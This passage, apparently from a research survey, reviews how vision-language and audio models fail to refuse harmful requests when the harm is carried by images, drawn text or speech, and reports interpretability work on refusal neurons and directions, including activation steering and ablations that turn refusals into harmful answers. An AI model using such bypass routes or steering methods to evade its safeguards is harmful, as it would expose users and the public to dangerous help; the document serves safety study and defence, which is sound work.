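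They then varied the picture while leaving the harmful text alone. First, they added noise to the generated pictures in HADES, in four steps up to pure noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a larger jailbreak-related shift and answered more often when the picture was clearer. However, noise removes all of a picture's content, so the model may have responded to relevant detail in general instead of harmful detail. In another experiment, they ranked the five generated pictures that HADES supplies for each request by how closely CLIP matched them to the text. Every rank contained the same requests, so wording could not explain the differences. The shift and the attack success rate both rose with similarity.

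These results are some evidence against the view that the model misses the harm, since a clearer picture should make it easier to notice. A relevant picture also gives the model material for an answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose refusals of harmful typed requests fell from 90.7 to 76.9 per cent when a harmful image was included. In about half of the newly answered cases, the model referred to the image before complying.

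Wei and colleagues also changed the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For harmful requests that the model had refused, they added the average jailbreak-related shift from those it had answered. The model then gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of the refused requests, compared with 1.6 per cent after a random change of the same size. Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes the shift, which restored many refusals.

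The jailbreak direction therefore controls refusal, but the experiment does not show whether the model still recognises the harm when it answers, because a direction that weakened recognition would also turn refusals into answers. Asking the steered model whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with text, would test this directly.

### Warnings inside harmful answers

Many of the harmful answers contained warnings, which Wei and colleagues take as further evidence of recognition. In their printed example, a model explains how to break into someone's device and then adds that hacking is illegal. The warning is a fairly convincing sign that the model had recognised the harm by the end of its answer.

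The overall count is less convincing because it comes from matching keywords. The list includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in harmless advice. The printed example contains "it is essential to cover your tracks", which would count as a safety warning by itself. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless requests would show how many matches to expect without any recognition of harm.

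The timing of a warning also matters, because it may come after the model has written out the harm in its own words. Wei and colleagues also found warnings when the typed text was neutral and the harm was in the image. In those cases, the model may have recognised the harm in its own answer rather than in the picture.

### A refusal signal before the answer

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for a signal that exists before the model writes anything. They collected words such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot" from refusals of harmful image requests. Like Xu and colleagues, they used the model's output matrix $W$ to turn the last-position activation $h_l$ at each layer $l$ into word scores. They then measured how closely these scores matched a vector $r$ that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word:

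$$F_l = \frac{(W h_l) \cdot r}{\lVert W h_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

The detector sums $F_l$ over the layers where $F_l$ best separates a few safe examples from a few unsafe ones, and flags an input whose total passes a threshold. The table gives the detector's AUC on two text collections and two image collections.

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) |
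|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

The activations evidently lean towards refusal words for many harmful inputs, including ones with images. This lean was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the final ones. It was weaker for indirectly worded requests than for direct ones and peaked in later layers, and it peaked later still when a generated picture accompanied the indirect request. This pattern is consistent with a model that begins to move towards refusal but does not refuse.

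However, the method measures how ready the model is to use refusal words, and only indirectly whether it has recognised harm. A high AUC means only that harmful inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones, which can be true even if none scores high enough for a refusal.

The 0.997 for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench is hard to reconcile with the results of Zou and colleagues, whose probes reached only about 65 per cent accuracy on image inputs from the same benchmark. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues also made drawn-text versions of their harmless examples, so their probes could not identify harmful inputs just by detecting drawn words.

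### When only the picture carries the harm

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested visual harm on a larger scale, giving six open models eight frames from each of several thousand harmful video clips. When the typed question was harmful too, the models refused 53 per cent of the time on average and gave harmful answers 36 per cent of the time. With a harmless-sounding question on the same topic, refusals fell to 14 per cent and harmful answers rose to 48 per cent.

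The models could usually identify the harm in the clips. On a subset of 300 clips, their descriptions of the harmful intent at least partly matched a reference in 1,619 of 1,800 cases (90 per cent). If this rate and the rate of harmful answers held for the same inputs, the models would have identified the intent and still given a harmful answer in at least 38 per cent of cases. In all six models, activations also lay less far along the refusal direction for a harmful clip with a harmless-sounding question than for a harmful typed question alone.

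But Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested understanding with separate prompts. A model that can describe the harm when asked to analyse a clip may not consider it when answering an ordinary question.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, examined this difference inside the model. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as what lies on a child's saucer. Both images come with the same typed question, which is harmless by itself, but one image makes the combination dangerous. The models had to judge whether each combination was safe and answer a perception question about the changed region, such as "Is the item on the saucer a laundry detergent pod?"

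| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images that the model judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, perception question right for the unsafe image | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Of these, perception question right for both images | 17 | 28 | 9 |

In 61 of the 78 failures, the model correctly identified the dangerous detail. A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, so the 54 cases in which it was right about both images are a more cautious count. By either count, most failures did not happen because the model couldn't see the detail.

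Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured how far the unsafe image moved the last-position activation along the direction from "safe" to "unsafe" verdicts. Compared with pairs that the model judged correctly, the movement was only 13 to 24 per cent as large when the model perceived the hazard but called the combination safe, and 1 to 3 per cent as large when it did not perceive the hazard.

They also traced where the signal was lost. Compared with correctly judged pairs, the activations at the text after the image shifted only 9 to 20 per cent as far under the safety question, but 75 to 85 per cent as far under the perception question. The image positions held the information, but it reached the text mostly when the question pointed to the detail. Perception questions can therefore make a model seem more aware of a hazard than it was when it judged safety.

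These models could see the detergent pod but still judged the combination safe when asked outright, which fits the explanation that models miss the harm. They did register some of it, since their confidence that an input was safe was usually higher for safe images than for unsafe ones (AUC 0.77 to 0.83). The experiment measured yes-or-no verdicts, mostly about everyday hazards, so the results may not apply to refusals of malicious requests.

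### Scoring recognition and refusal separately

A single refusal rate cannot distinguish a model that recognised the harm but still answered from one that missed it. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, use another model to judge whether each response shows awareness of the specific hazard and, separately, whether it withholds the requested help.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
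| Recognised the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Missed the hazard | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Wei and colleagues' explanation predicts informed compliance. Deflection, which includes answering only the innocent reading of a request, is consistent with the model missing the harm. Lee and colleagues use the grid for explicitly harmful requests and report genuine refusals as their safety measure, so how common informed compliance is remains unclear.

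They also tested whether the signal that reveals harm drives refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse pairs of an image and a question that are harmless separately but dangerous together. They used nine methods to find directions that separated these pairs from harmless ones, then ablated each direction while the model answered 80 dangerous pairs. Before ablation, 76.2 per cent of its answers were safe.

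| What they removed | AUC for detecting harm | Change in safe answers (points) | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 1.000 | −2.5 | 99.5 |
| Logistic probe | 1.000 | −7.5 | 98.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.829 | −11.7 | 99.1 |
| Random directions | 0.678 | −10.5 | 95.4 |
| Main axes of paired differences (RePE) | 0.805 | −45 | 40.4 |

Removing the perfect detectors changed safety less than removing random directions did. The methods that reduced safety much more also made many answers incoherent. Lee and colleagues conclude that recognition and refusal are causally decoupled.

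That conclusion is too strong for this test. The random control removed four directions at once, while several detectors were single directions. Lee and colleagues also note that the effect of an ablation depended on how much the activations vary along a direction, and a direction can detect harm well even when the activations hardly vary along it. Removing such a direction changes little, and other directions may carry the same information. Perfect detection also doesn't prove that the model recognised the danger. Each dangerous combination contained both a particular image and a particular question, while the comparison inputs lacked at least one of them, so a probe could score well by adding up separate clues from the image and the question. The result does show that a direction's success at detecting harm is a poor guide to its influence on refusal.

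### Which explanation fits which input?

When harm is typed out in full, the evidence suggests that models recognise it but fail to refuse. This failure has become much rarer in newer models. When Wei and colleagues added a picture with drawn keywords, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 84.9 per cent of HADES requests and 81.4 per cent of MM-SafetyBench requests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 2.4 and 6.0 per cent.

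When harmful words were drawn in an image beside neutral text, the answers that Zhang and colleagues checked usually addressed the harmful request, so the models had read the words. The evidence is divided on whether the models also registered the words as harmful. Zou and colleagues found little separation between these inputs and harmless ones using probes, but the HiddenDetect scores showed a great deal.

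When danger arises only from combining a picture with a question, a failure to refuse is better explained by the model missing the harm, even though it usually sees the object. Newer models have the same problem. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-26B judged 32 of the 60 unsafe images safe, although it had correctly identified the dangerous detail in 25 of those 32. Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B judged 24 safe and had identified the detail in 22 of those.

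## Do harmful pictures and drawn words use the same machinery as typed words?

A typed request for bomb-making instructions, the same request drawn in an image, and a picture of a bomb can all lead to a refusal, but perhaps through different parts of the backbone. If they share those parts, safety training on text should give some protection against harmful images; otherwise, images need their own safety training. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied this in ten open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They counted refusals, then searched for the individual neurons that produce them.

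### Refusals of drawn words and of pictures

Their test set, VISAFE-EVAL, combines 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. That makes 24 combinations per request and about 11,300 inputs per model. With the neutral instruction, all the harm is in the image. The table compares refusal rates for those inputs with the rates for the same requests typed without an image.

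| Model | Typed request (%) | Drawn words, neutral text (%) | Picture, neutral text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
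| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

All ten models refused drawn words more often than pictures. For seven of them, the refusal rate for drawn words was within 5 points of the rate for typed words. Li, Zhang and colleagues infer that the models read the drawn words and then handle them as text.

Qwen2.5-VL lost 12 points here but 32 in the paired test by Zhang and colleagues. The choice of requests may explain much of the difference, since VISAFE-EVAL contains only requests that most of the models refused as text.

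The rates for pictures are harder to interpret. The pictures are scenes from MM-SafetyBench for 370 of the requests and newly generated images for the other 102, and a scene often leaves the harmful intent unclear. A model can reasonably answer an innocent reading of the scene, but the judge, GPT-4o, had to label every answer as either refusal or compliance. So some of the gap between pictures and drawn words probably comes from pictures that didn't convey the harm. The published results also lack a baseline that pairs the neutral instruction with a harmless picture.

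The unrelated harmless questions do have such a baseline. With an ordinary photograph beside the question, the models refused 2 to 37 per cent of the time. Replacing the photograph with a harmful picture raised refusals by more than 8 percentage points in only one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, where they rose from 8.8 to 24.8 per cent. Replacing it with drawn harmful words raised refusals by 9 to 46 points in eight models, though not in the two versions of Qwen3.5. Harmful words in an image can evidently trigger a refusal even when the user asks about something else, but harmful scenes rarely do. Part of the rise with drawn words might come from the presence of any drawn text, but most of the models Ren and colleagues tested almost never refused harmless drawn words.

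Models also seem to refuse more often when the drawn words state more of the request. D'Incà and colleagues tested five recent models on HADES images, in which a harmful picture carries words that hint at the harm. The models refused 77 to 97 per cent of the time when the typed request was harmful, but only 17 to 65 per cent when the typed text was neutral. InternVL3.5-8B had the lowest rate, 17 per cent, yet it refused 89 per cent of the VISAFE-EVAL requests that were written entirely in the image. The size of this difference is uncertain because the two studies used different requests and D'Incà and colleagues counted only stock refusal phrases.

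### Searching for the neurons behind refusal

A model could refuse typed words, drawn words and pictures at similar rates without using the same parts for all three. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for neurons that cause refusal. They define a neuron as one number in a layer's MLP or attention output, read at the last input position. A model has about a million such neurons.

The search has three stages. In the first, the researchers keep harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and train probes to tell their activations apart. This leaves around 2,000 candidate neurons per model, and the 500 highest-ranked go forward. In the second stage, they replace one candidate's value at a time with its average over harmless requests. They then measure how much less probability the model gives to words that begin a refusal. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average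 fall for neuron $n$ over 250 harmful requests, its score is

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the falls for 300 other neurons. A candidate passes if its effect is too large to be a plausible chance result, after a correction for testing many neurons.

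The third stage searches for backup neurons, which may take over when others stop contributing to refusal and which a single search would miss. The researchers hold the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeat the whole search, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

For typed text, the search used 900 harmful requests and 900 ordinary instructions. For images, it used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images from another new collection, VISAFE-DETECT. About 86 per cent of the harmful images are real photographs. Every image comes with the same neutral instruction, so the typed words cannot reveal which images are harmful.

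### Many neurons for text, few for images

The text search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01 per cent of the total on average. The image search found between 0 and 9, although it covered one more component of each layer. The next table gives these counts and the percentage-point change in refusals when the researchers ablated each set by fixing its neurons at their average values on harmless inputs. The column for typed harm averages over all eight image conditions, including the one with no image.

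| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Pictures, text neurons ablated | Pictures, image neurons ablated | Typed harm, text neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −24.5 | +6.8 | −72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −26.3 | +24.0 | −87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −14.5 | +7.0 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −25.6 | +5.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −32.7 | +1.5 | −8.0 |
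| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −9.2 | +5.3 | −40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −13.6 | −2.1 | −43.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −24.3 | −6.9 | −48.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.4 | – | −26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | +0.2 | – | −65.0 |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. Refusals fell in every model except GLM-4.1V, which refused only 10 per cent of the pictures before ablation. The researchers had found these neurons without using any images, so refusal of pictures must depend partly on the same neurons as refusal of text. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because ablation changed general knowledge scores by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with completed tests.

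The image neurons look unimportant next to the text neurons, but the comparison is lopsided. In Qwen2.5-VL, it is between 105 text neurons and one image neuron. Ablating that image neuron cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the collection used to find it, but the effect disappeared on the VISAFE-EVAL pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that such neurons respond to surface features of the images used to find them, more than four-fifths of which came from one source.

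The image search confirmed few neurons, even though it covered all the components in which the researchers had found the text neurons, and dozens of those neurons seem to help produce refusals of pictures. One likely reason is that the search tested neurons one at a time. A single neuron's effect may be too small to stand out from the controls, even when ninety neurons together have a large effect. The measure could also miss refusals that begin with a description of the image, since it uses only the first word of the answer. The search found no image neurons in Gemma-4-31B, although that model refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful detection images. The count for images therefore includes only neurons with a detectable effect of their own, and many more may be involved.

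The shared neurons may also have little to do with recognising harm. The researchers selected them for their effect on the first words of a refusal, so they could belong to a late step common to all refusals, whatever triggered them. Some may control only the wording. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablation made stock refusal phrases much rarer on the 472 typed requests, but actual refusals fell only 9 per cent as much as the stock phrases did. In Gemma-4-31B, the two fell almost equally on those requests, but on another set of typed requests actual refusals again fell only 9 per cent as much.

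Li, Zhang and colleagues report ablations with the neutral instruction for pictures but not for drawn words, so the most relevant result for drawn words is missing. Drawn words plausibly activate the text neurons, given how closely the refusal rates match, but the ablations do not test this.

### Shared neurons under a looser definition

Three other papers from 2026 report neurons that text and images share. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked the MLP neurons in each layer by their average activation and the size of their effect on the layer's output. They took the top 3 per cent for harmful inputs and removed any that were also in the top 3 per cent for harmless ones. They did this separately for text, images and sound, and kept the neurons that appeared in all three sets.

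Shared neurons are those that appear both when the harm is mainly in the image and when it is mainly in the text. Masking them in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the attack success rate on a benchmark of images with text from 29.7 to 52.1 per cent, while masking the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.7. The results for a second model, VITA-1.5, were similar. *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses the same definition of shared neurons.

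Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, ranked neurons in nearly the same way in Qwen3-VL-8B. Li, Zhang and colleagues had found only three image neurons in that model. Masking the selected neurons raised the share of unsafe answers from 31 to 51 per cent when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 20 to 58 per cent when it was mainly in the text. The neurons selected for the two kinds of harm overlapped moderately.

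These findings are consistent with the low counts for images. The looser method selects neurons that are unusually active on harmful inputs and masks them all together, so it can include neurons whose separate effects are tiny. The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different benchmarks, so a neuron could qualify by responding to a topic or a style of question rather than to harm. In *SafeNexus*, the text, image and sound versions came from the same underlying requests, which makes overlap more likely. Still, the random controls show that the selected neurons matter for safe behaviour on image inputs, which agrees with the 20-point fall from ablating text neurons.

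### How many directions does refusal depend on?

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for directions, which combine many neurons. They used generalized eigenvalue decomposition, which ranks directions by how well they separate harmful from harmless activations. They ablated the top $k$ directions at one layer and counted stock refusal phrases. The table shows the changes for Qwen2.5-VL in percentage points, with an equal number of random directions as a control. The last column subtracts the effect of the random directions on images.

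| Directions ablated | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random | Images, net of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The effect on text levels off at about five directions, while the effect on images grows until about fifty. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is concentrated in a few directions for text but spread over many for images.

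The figures give little support to either half of this conclusion. The effect on text levels off while it is still small. In four of the five models tested, ablating five directions lowered text refusals by only 2 to 7 points, so most of what produces those refusals must lie elsewhere or recover in later layers. In the fifth, GLM-4.1V, they fell by 48 points. Arditi and colleagues made refusals rare in text models by ablating a single direction, but at every layer.

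For images, the random directions also do more damage as their number grows. With that damage subtracted, one direction lowers refusals by 25 points and fifty lower them by 28, so a single direction accounts for most of the effect specific to harmful images in Qwen2.5-VL. In the three Qwen3-VL models, the effect on images also grew between five and fifty directions, for example from 7 to 42 points in the 2B model, but those tests did not use random directions as a control. Refusals of images may be easier to disturb because they start closer to the refusal threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the extra directions relate to safety or to visual content in general.

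### Model size and native training

Larger models did not consistently have more of these neurons. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the search found 48 text neurons and 4 image neurons in the 2B model, 92 and 3 in the 8B, and 73 and 1 in the 32B. The 2B model refused 56 per cent of harmful pictures and the 8B refused 89 per cent, but the 32B did no better than the 8B.

Four of the ten models are described as natively multimodal: the two versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V. They show the same contrast between text and images, with 51 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 image neurons. Native training evidently did not produce a compact set of neurons for refusing images, or at least not one this search could find. The label "natively multimodal" comes from how developers released the models, so it does not guarantee that they were trained on images from the start.

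Results from the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B suggest that other differences matter more. Both versions refused nearly all the typed requests and at least 94 per cent of the drawn ones. The ordinary version also refused 93 per cent of requests with harmful pictures, but the thinking version refused only 51 per cent. A model that reasons before answering may find an innocent interpretation more easily for a picture than for a written request, but the study did not examine the reasoning.

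### Which layers respond to harm?

Some researchers attribute the problem to timing or depth. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that older vision-language models check for harm before they have understood the image. They took 100 harmful requests that a model had refused and measured how much removing each attention head, one of the separate units that make up a layer's attention, changed the final layer's activations. They ranked the heads by this effect, then excluded those that were equally important for ordinary questions.

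The remaining heads were mostly in the earlier layers. Ablating just five of them made LLaVA-1.5 answer 59 per cent of the requests it had previously refused, and MiniGPT-v2 67 per cent. In a t-SNE map of MiniGPT-v2's activations, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in early layers, clearly separated around layer 15, and mixed again near the end. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that the safety check happens before the model has finished interpreting the image, and that later layers lose much of that interpretation as they turn it into words.

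The ablations show that these heads matter for refusal, but the evidence about timing is weaker. The harmful and harmless inputs came from different benchmarks, so the groups on the map could reflect style or the presence of drawn text. For their defence, the researchers paired a "safety" layer with a layer of fuller understanding, choosing layers 13 and 15 in two models and 17 and 18 in the third. A gap of one or two layers is weak evidence that one process finishes before the other begins. The three models also answered 91 to 99 per cent of harmful requests in the main test, so the refused requests used to find the heads were a small and probably unusual group.

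Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, propose instead that the layers that detect harm in text stay inactive for images. They compared last-position activations within pairs of requests to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, using 100 pairs per condition. Each pair contained either two harmless requests or one harmless and one harmful request. If a layer distinguishes harm, its activations should be less similar in the mixed pairs than in the harmless pairs.

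For typed requests, this difference appeared at about layer 9, peaked near layer 20 and then shrank. For images with harmless typed text, the researchers found no significant difference in layers 9 through 20. They also trained small additions to the input that make the model refuse harmful images, and the response to these additions rose in the same layers. Those layers can therefore take part in refusing images, although any input trained to cause refusals might be expected to act there.

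The missing difference for images may come from using cosine similarity. As in Xu and colleagues' comparison of images with captions, this measure has a weakness, because a large component that all images share can hide a smaller one related to harm. Consider a simplified example with two coordinates, where the first is the position along the refusal direction and the second represents visual content. A harmless image at (6, 20) and a harmful one at (8, 20) have a cosine of 0.996. Subtracting a shared component of (7, 18) from both moves them to (−1, 2) and (1, 2) and lowers their cosine to 0.6, although their distance along the refusal direction is still 2.

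The contrast between text and images could also come from a difference in refusal rather than in harm recognition. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused only about a quarter of harmful image requests, and it may have refused far more of the typed ones.

### Subtracting what images have in common

D'Incà and colleagues subtracted such a shared component in an experiment. They first computed a refusal direction from typed requests alone, using up to 100 harmful instructions that a model had refused and 100 ordinary ones that it had answered. They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images from a collection called ViSU. When they amplified each activation's component along the text direction, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. At some layers, however, the models also refused many safe images. Gemma 3 4B refused 96 per cent of them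 when the researchers amplified the component at layer 10.

To measure how well the direction distinguishes the two kinds of image, D'Incà and colleagues defined a separation score. With $U$ for the activations of unsafe images, $S$ for those of safe images and $r$ for the refusal direction, it is

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{h \in U} \cos(h, r) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S} \cos(h, r).$$

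A positive score means that, on average, unsafe images point more towards refusal than safe ones. The score was low in all three models tested, and close to zero in Gemma 3. Safe and unsafe images both pointed towards refusal, apparently because of something all images share.

The researchers estimated this shared component from images of random colours, which have no meaningful content. They averaged the activations of $N$ such images and subtracted the average from every other activation:

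$$\mu_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad \hat{h} = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}.$$

After this re-centring, the separation score rose in all three models. In a two-dimensional plot for Gemma 3, unsafe images moved towards the refused typed requests and safe images towards the answered ones.

It would be easy to read this as the recovery of information that the raw activations lacked, but subtraction cannot add any. For any safe and unsafe image,

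$$r \cdot (h_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) - r \cdot (h_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) = r \cdot h_{\text{unsafe}} - r \cdot h_{\text{safe}},$$

so the distance between them along the refusal direction stays the same. The score rises because a cosine divides by the length of the activation, and the activations become shorter. In the two-coordinate example, the score is 0.08 before the subtraction and 0.89 after it, with a distance of 2 both times. The difference between safe and unsafe images was already there, but it was small compared with the rest of the activation.

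Re-centring changes where zero lies, which matters for a defence that steers an input only if it falls on the refusal side of zero. The table shows how often five models refused ViSU images under such a defence, with and without re-centring. Without any defence, the models refused at most 0.5 per cent of the safe images and 0.2 to 22.9 per cent of the unsafe ones.

| Model | Safe, no re-centring (%) | Unsafe, no re-centring (%) | Safe, re-centred (%) | Unsafe, re-centred (%) |
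|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused almost every image. With re-centring, it refused about nine times as many unsafe images as safe ones. In the two Qwen models, the text direction already distinguished safe from unsafe images well, and re-centring mainly lowered refusals of both. Re-centring with only eight coloured images gave almost the same results as with 128, so the component these images share must be very stable.

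This is the best evidence that a refusal direction learned from text also carries information about harm in pictures. It is compatible with the lack of a difference in layers 9 to 20 of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, because a signal along one direction can have little effect on the similarity of whole activations. It is also compatible with the scarcity of image neurons, since a direction can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons. However, the separation score compares only averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily. Captioning an unsafe picture is also a different task from giving instructions based on it.

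### Do images push activations towards refusal or away from it?

D'Incà and colleagues found that raw image activations lean towards refusal. Zou and colleagues found the reverse in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, where images moved harmful requests towards the safe side.

The different starting points explain at least part of this disagreement. Zou and colleagues' comparison starts from harmful text, which makes a shift towards safety more likely, whereas a caption request is harmless and starts near the safe end. An image that moved every activation towards the middle would make harmful requests look safer and caption requests look more dangerous.

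An activation can have a positive cosine with the refusal direction and still fall on the harmless side, because the midpoint between harmful and harmless text along that direction may not be at zero. In the invented two-dimensional example, the midpoint was at 2.

The models may also differ. In the blank-image tests, Qwen3-VL-8B and a larger Gemma 3 model became stricter, and one version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser. These results fit that explanation, except that InternVL3.5-8B also became looser.

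Yin and colleagues compared the average shift caused by images with a direction computed from refused and answered typed requests. The cosine was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer, including those from LLaVA-1.5, and averaged 0.35. This is better evidence that the two directions overlap than of which way images push the models. The positive cosine might suggest that images push even the older models towards refusal, but one of the defences in the audit subtracts the text direction to restore refusals, which would make sense only if that direction pointed towards answering. A cosine of 0.35 also means that only about 12 per cent of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction.

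Gemma 3's raw activations leaned towards refusal for both safe and unsafe ViSU images, but the model refused only 0.1 per cent of the safe images and 18.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. Activations that would suggest refusal for typed text evidently do not have the same effect when an image is present. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues having to fit a separate refusal threshold for image inputs.

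## Does spoken harm register in the same place as written harm?

Speech allows a cleaner comparison with text than images do, because a researcher can read a typed request aloud without changing the words. If the model then refuses the spoken version less often, the wording cannot be the reason. The backbone still receives the two versions differently, with speech arriving as vectors from an audio encoder instead of token embeddings.

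### The same request, typed and spoken

In GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together, refusal carried over almost completely from text to speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe output in 95 per cent of typed tests and in 93 per cent of the same tests read by a synthetic voice. It avoided needless refusals in 81 per cent of typed tests and 82 per cent of spoken ones.

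Open models give less consistent results. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, tested three generations of Alibaba's Qwen audio models on harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Model | Typed question | Spoken question | Spoken question with a typed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.49 | not supported | 56.65 |
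| Qwen2-Audio | 10.93 | 6.17 | 28.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.09 | 8.63 | 10.00 |

Speech alone produced fewer harmful responses than typing did. In the two older models, the rate of harmful responses rose sharply only when a typed instruction came with the speech. An instruction like the one Yang and colleagues use elsewhere, "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio", refers to the harm indirectly and also pushes the model to answer. The neutral typed lines that accompany harmful images do the same, so part of the models' apparent weakness on spoken harm may come from the instruction.

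The choice of test set matters at least as much. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, 2026) and Lin, Li and colleagues (*SARSteer*, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5-Omni on harmful speech, with these results.

| Study | Spoken test set | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | AdvBench | 0.19 |
| Roh and colleagues | SafetyBench | 3.41 |
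| Yang and colleagues | Questions alone | 8.63 |
| Lin and colleagues | FigStep questions with a typed instruction | 42.0 |

Different classifiers judged the responses, but that alone is unlikely to explain a range from 0.19 to 42 per cent. AdvBench is old and widely used, and developers have probably trained their models on similar requests. On the FigStep questions, the newer Qwen3-Omni gave harmful answers only 7.2 per cent of the time.

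A model can also have both a high refusal rate and a high rate of harmful answers. Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0 per cent of the harmful FigStep questions in Lin and colleagues' test, yet a judge model rated 51.6 per cent of its answers harmful. These figures total 113.6 per cent, so at least 13.6 per cent of the answers were counted as both refusals and harmful. The refusal count relies on phrases such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", which also occur in compliant answers. The judge, in turn, labelled some safe answers harmful. When human annotators checked 500 answers, they found that 43 of the 226 it had called harmful were safe.

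*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) reports no successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni from 246 harmful questions, whether typed or read aloud without interference. It counted an attack as successful if the model gave an affirmative response. Foo and Lee, however, excluded LLaMA-Omni from their study because it refused almost nothing. Both results can be right if LLaMA-Omni often neither refuses nor gives useful help, and *SPIRIT* does describe its responses as less useful and less harmful than Qwen2-Audio's.

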